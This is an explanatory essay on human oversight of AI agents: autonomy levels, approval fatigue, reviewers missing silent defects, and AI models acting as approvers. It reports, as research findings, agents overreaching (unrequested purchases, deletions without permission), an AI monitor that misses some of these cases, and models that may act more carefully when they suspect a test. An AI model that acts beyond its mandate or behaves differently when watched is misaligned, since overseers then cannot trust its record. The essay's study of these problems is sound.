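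There is no accepted definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Users can also be unsure of their own role. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and co-authors in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over, and others hesitated to give the agent instructions because they couldn't tell how much it would do in response.

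Unlike BlueCruise, which does one job on roads its designers have chosen, an agent can be given almost any job its user types, and its only operating limits may be the files, accounts and websites it can reach. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all its possible sequences of actions in advance, because it is designed to be flexible. It also acts faster than a person can review its steps. The user has to get the work done and also check that the agent does it safely, and these goals conflict whenever checking slows the work.

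An agent is easier to supervise than an automated car in that it can usually wait overnight when it asks for permission, so its user rarely has to decide within seconds. The main constraint is the user's attention, because the requests and results keep coming.

### Grading the user's role

In 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels of autonomy for agents and named each after the user's role. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) illustrates the levels with examples from government offices.

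| Level | User's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: gives each command | An official asks about a policy, and the agent finds and summarizes the rules |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the work | The agent drafts a permit assessment, and the official edits parts of it |
| 3 | Consultant: gives direction when the agent asks | The agent plans a review and asks which laws to look at first |
| 4 | Approver: signs off on consequential actions | The agent prepares a whole case file and waits for approval before changing the official record |
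| 5 | Observer: monitors and can intervene | The agent runs compliance checks by itself, and a supervisor looks at the exceptions it flags |

Designers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and they can set it low even for a very capable agent. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, which depends on what an agent can do with its tools. For example, an agent that works unsupervised but can only read public web pages has high autonomy and low agency. The reverse is true of an agent that can make payments but asks before each one.

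Like the SAE levels for cars, these levels describe the user's role, so an approver who clicks "yes" without reading is still an approver. Users may also find it hard to recognize which role they have. Wu, Wermke and colleagues planned to ask developers about these five levels in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), but people who tested the questionnaire found the options difficult and slow to interpret. The researchers switched to a simple scale from close supervision to independent work.

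### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose a framework with separate scales for an agent's technical capability and the autonomy an organization allows it. They all work for the oil company ExxonMobil, where an agent's mistake could affect physical equipment as well as data.

| Level | What the agent can do (C) | What the organization allows (A) |
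|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give a result when someone calls it | Carry out single tasks on request |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Give advice that people carry out |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a defined task | Act under supervision |
| 4 | Work out how to reach an open-ended goal | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, without approval for each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation | Run an operation within policies that people set beforehand |

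Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which limits its autonomy, so an agent at capability level C3 can have at most autonomy level A3. They then consider whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and allow less autonomy if it is not. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system. This process closely resembles the rule that authority should not exceed ability, applied here to the machine.

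At A3, a person must approve each action unless it is reversible or there is a way to limit its harm. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a code repository, which keeps the earlier versions, with one that sends control commands to a chemical process. Suppose both agents are at C4 and their organizations allow them A3.

| | Code change | Command to a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
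| If the action is wrong | A developer restores the earlier version | The chemicals may already have reacted |
| When a person has to notice | Before the faulty code does damage, perhaps days later | Before the command runs |
| What that person needs | The ability to find faults in code, and time to look | Knowledge of the plant's present state and of what the command will do to it |
| Suitable arrangement | The agent acts, and a developer reviews the result | An engineer approves each command, or the agent only gives advice (A2) |

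The demands on the supervisor therefore differ greatly even when the capability and permission are the same. Approving the plant command also does not make it safer to undo because, as Safin and Balta stress, reversibility depends on the action and not on who authorizes it.

Reviewers also have to consider what happens after the action. If the online shop automatically publishes every code change, a faulty one could charge hundreds of customers twice before anyone restored the old version, and restoring it would not refund them. Holding each change in a test copy of the shop until someone checks it would keep the change reversible in practice.

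Neither of the framework's scales rates the supervisor. Zheng and colleagues describe the human's role at A3 as "eyes on", but an organization that assigns this level still has to find out what its supervisors notice.

### What users do with permission requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. An approval rate alone cannot show whether users are careful. Douer and Meyer's measure of the human share cannot show this either. The machine's output is always a request to act, so it doesn't help predict which requests the user will refuse, and the formula therefore gives a share of 1 even if users refuse only one request in a thousand.

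How users behave as they gain experience is more informative. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. A *turn* lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
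| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 32% of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody knows how many of the turns that users didn't interrupt also needed an interruption.

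The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. If an agent took one action every ten seconds, a 45-minute turn would contain 270 actions. A user who came back at the end would have to reconstruct what happened from a summary and a long log.

Users are also less involved in harder work. Across agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower.

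Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 developers after interviewing 18. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that answering every request would remove the benefit of speed, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

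Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that those who reviewed an agent's code carefully did not necessarily review its actions carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewing code is not enough because an agent can leak a password or delete a database without leaving any trace in the code it delivers.

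The survey also found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2.1%. The other results give little reason to think that the best supervisors gave their agents the most freedom, which could have justified the differences between developers. Developers who granted more autonomy tended to look less closely at requests and did not use more safeguards. For six of the seven kinds of action, developers who worked on systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm gave approval without close review more often than other developers did.

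Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were not more careful either. Of these developers, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not know of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Both surveys rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own behavior, and people probably describe themselves as more careful than they are.

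### Whether reviewers catch errors

Experiments can show what people miss, because the researchers know where the errors are. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or had a "silent" defect that passed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects, and were highly confident when they missed them. Some made only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

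This is like a car missing a hazard without warning the driver. The study also casts doubt on the common practice of accepting code because it passes its tests, since people notice the kind of defect that tests could catch anyway.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as making purchases and sending messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually, a second had an AI model review the actions, and a third set standing rules beforehand. The third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

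The standing rules gave the weakest protection. The share of overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with individual approval and 14.5 points lower than with the AI reviewer. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions, and they usually said yes when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through under the rules.

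Individual approval also appears to have been far from reliable. The 140 rules came from 35 people who wrote four each. Together they faced 245 excessive actions and let through about 60% of them. The rate for participants who approved actions individually was 20 points lower, which is still about 40%. These participants made only 18 decisions in one simulated day, so fatigue can hardly have been the main reason. They may not have recognized that an action went beyond the request, or may have thought it useful anyway. A real user might also accept an unrequested purchase on purpose, which the study would count as a failure.

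### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The first part of their argument applies the ironies of automation to agents. Users lose practice at the work they have to check, and they fall back on shortcuts because the requests are numerous and mostly harmless.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they present as a risk and not as something researchers have observed. Developers often train AI models on signals from users, including their approval of results. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and reads easily, training could reward those qualities over correct work. The next model would then be harder to check, and its users would check it less.

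Much of their evidence comes from people who were not supervising agents.

| Claim | Whom the evidence concerns |
|---|---|
| Overseers trust an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it will do, and take passing tests as proof of correct code | Experienced developers who use coding agents, in a study by Dhanorkar and co-authors |
| Approving requests is tedious, and attention fades | Agent users describing their own experience |
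| Critical thinking declines | Mainly people who use chatbots and similar tools |
| People accept wrong suggestions | Mainly people who use decision aids |
| Supervisors lose awareness and skill | Operators of older kinds of automation |

Only the first two rows concern agents, and neither measures a loss of ability over time. According to the 2026 surveys, a third of practitioners have become less careful, but that may be complacency rather than lost skill. Anthropic's interruption data could even suggest that some users become better supervisors. However, one of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that relying on AI was making their coding skills "rusty".

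The comparison with older automation is still a good reason for concern. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it, which leaves plenty of time for any loss of skill to develop.

Users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience, but approval rates don't measure whether those changes help them catch more errors. Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize, and that agents are improving too fast for people to settle into good habits.

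Supervision is also tiring. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. An agent can save its user a lot of typing but leave them spending most of their day on the hardest part of the job.

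### Asking for approval less often

If people stop reading approval requests because there are too many, agents could ask only about actions that are risky or hard to undo. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions, only about 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If agents asked only about those, a user who now gets 1,000 requests would get about eight, few enough to think about carefully.

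Users already make this distinction to some extent. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But someone has to sort the actions beforehand, and they may sort them wrongly. For example, reading a file of passwords changes nothing on the computer, but if the agent then sends the passwords elsewhere, nobody can make them secret again. The remedy therefore needs both people who can foresee which actions could do harm and users who can judge the few remaining requests. Yan's participants had difficulty judging requests even though they were written in plain language.

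Mitchell and colleagues also suggest *batch review*, in which the agent completes a unit of work and presents all the changes together. Six edits to a checkout page may make little sense individually, but a display of every changed line (a "diff") shows how they fit together. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action, including destructive commands, without close review. This is only an association, and careful people may simply check both diffs and actions closely.

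Batch review requires understanding someone else's finished work. More than half of the developers in the same survey had trouble reviewing large changes or spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Smaller batches would be easier to understand but would bring back frequent interruptions. Because the review comes after the work, it suits the online shop's code but not the chemical plant.

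### An AI system as the approver

Another way to reduce the number of requests is to have a second AI model answer them. In Claude Code's "auto mode", routine actions such as reading files or editing code within the project go ahead without review. The second model checks the rest against a list of dangerous actions and against what the user asked for. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person has to decide.

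Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work, and the system wrongly blocked only 0.4% of them. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, for example by deleting something without clear permission. The system missed 17% of these, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

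Whether this is an improvement depends on what it replaces. Anthropic says it is much safer than switching off all approval requests, arguably worse than careful manual approval, and no substitute for human review where the stakes are high. A comparison with ordinary users, who may approve by habit, would be more useful than either of these comparisons. Yan's experiment comes closest to this. In it, people approving requests individually blocked somewhat more overreach than the AI reviewer did.

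People still have to decide which errors are tolerable and set the rules that the reviewing model applies. When the agent stops after repeated blocks, its user, who may have spent the past hour on something else, has to understand a situation that two AI systems could not resolve.

AI can also help the overseer directly. Mitchell and colleagues propose automatic checks of facts that require no judgment, and "guardian agents" that alert users when they seem to be reviewing less carefully. A guardian agent could detect, for instance, that a user now approves long changes as quickly as short ones. It would have to distinguish fatigue from growing expertise, the same problem adaptive automation has with drivers and pilots. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and employers could use the data to judge staff.

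### Autonomy that an agent earns

Many proposals would start an agent with little freedom and give it more as it proves reliable. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages. The agent at first only advises, then shares planning and work with people, then carries out limited tasks under review, and finally works more independently within rules that people can audit. The paper illustrates this with an agent that answers customers' emails but does not test it.

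The approach is sensible because it bases permission on evidence, and an organization can reverse each step. But the evidence depends on how well reviewers find defects. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks, of which 50 contain silent defects, and its reviewers catch ten. The record shows a success rate of 99%, although the true rate is 95%. If the organization gives the agent more autonomy based on this record, it will reduce human review because the reviewers missed 40 defects.

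Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If an agent takes 3,000 actions without a serious error, its supervisors can be 95% confident only that its serious error rate is below about one in 1,000. At 10,000 actions a day, it could still average up to ten serious errors daily. This estimate holds only if future tasks resemble past ones. A thousand ordinary refund requests are little evidence of how the email agent will respond to a customer who threatens to sue or reports an injury. If the company replaces the underlying model, part of the record no longer describes the system in use.

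Some models can also recognize signs that they are being tested. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, good test results may not predict how it will behave in real use. Records from real use are less affected by this problem, but people usually arrange tests for situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for.

Earned autonomy therefore still requires people who can find hidden errors, design realistic tests and interpret an agent's record without reading too much into it. They need to keep these skills after the agent is promoted, because a serious failure could send it back from the fourth stage to the second. Its former collaborators would then have to start planning and checking again, perhaps after a year of doing neither.

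### Full autonomy and empty approval

In an earlier 2025 paper, Mitchell and co-authors argued that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. As Safin and Balta summarize it, the risk to people rises steadily with autonomy, and agents that leave people some meaningful oversight balance risks and benefits better. Each decision handed to the machine removes a chance for a person to stop an error before it spreads. The argument is stronger because an agent's good record is unreliable evidence of safety, so an organization may not be able to tell when the agent is safe enough to work alone.

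The argument is weaker for agents that can do very little. Safin and Balta describe an agent that monitors new legislation and posts summaries on an internal page. It can run with almost no supervision because it cannot change any official record, and a bad summary does limited harm. They suggest that the more autonomy an agent has, the less it should be able to affect. On this view, the agents to avoid are those that can make payments, submit legal filings or control machinery when nobody can intervene.

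The opposite worry is that a person's approval may provide very little oversight. Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action, because such laws would create "friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and would benefit from fewer restrictions, but the independent surveys support its main factual claim that many users approve requests without reading them closely. A rule that requires approval can also place users in a moral crumple zone, where they are blamed for failures they had little control over.

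However, individual approval gave better protection than standing rules in Yan's experiment, and it probably works best when there are few requests and people know enough to judge them. Someone can oppose full autonomy for agents that control chemical plants and still regard a constant stream of approval requests as a poor safeguard. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight, which is not the same as requiring approval for every action.

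Suppose the plant's agent sends 800 commands during an eight-hour shift. An engineer who has to approve them all gets 36 seconds for each, with no breaks, and will soon approve them by habit. If the plant's designers let the agent make small adjustments within safe limits without approval, and enforce those limits with a separate shutdown system, perhaps eight commands that could cause serious harm will still need the engineer's approval. The engineer can then spend several minutes on each, check the plant's readings and ask a colleague.
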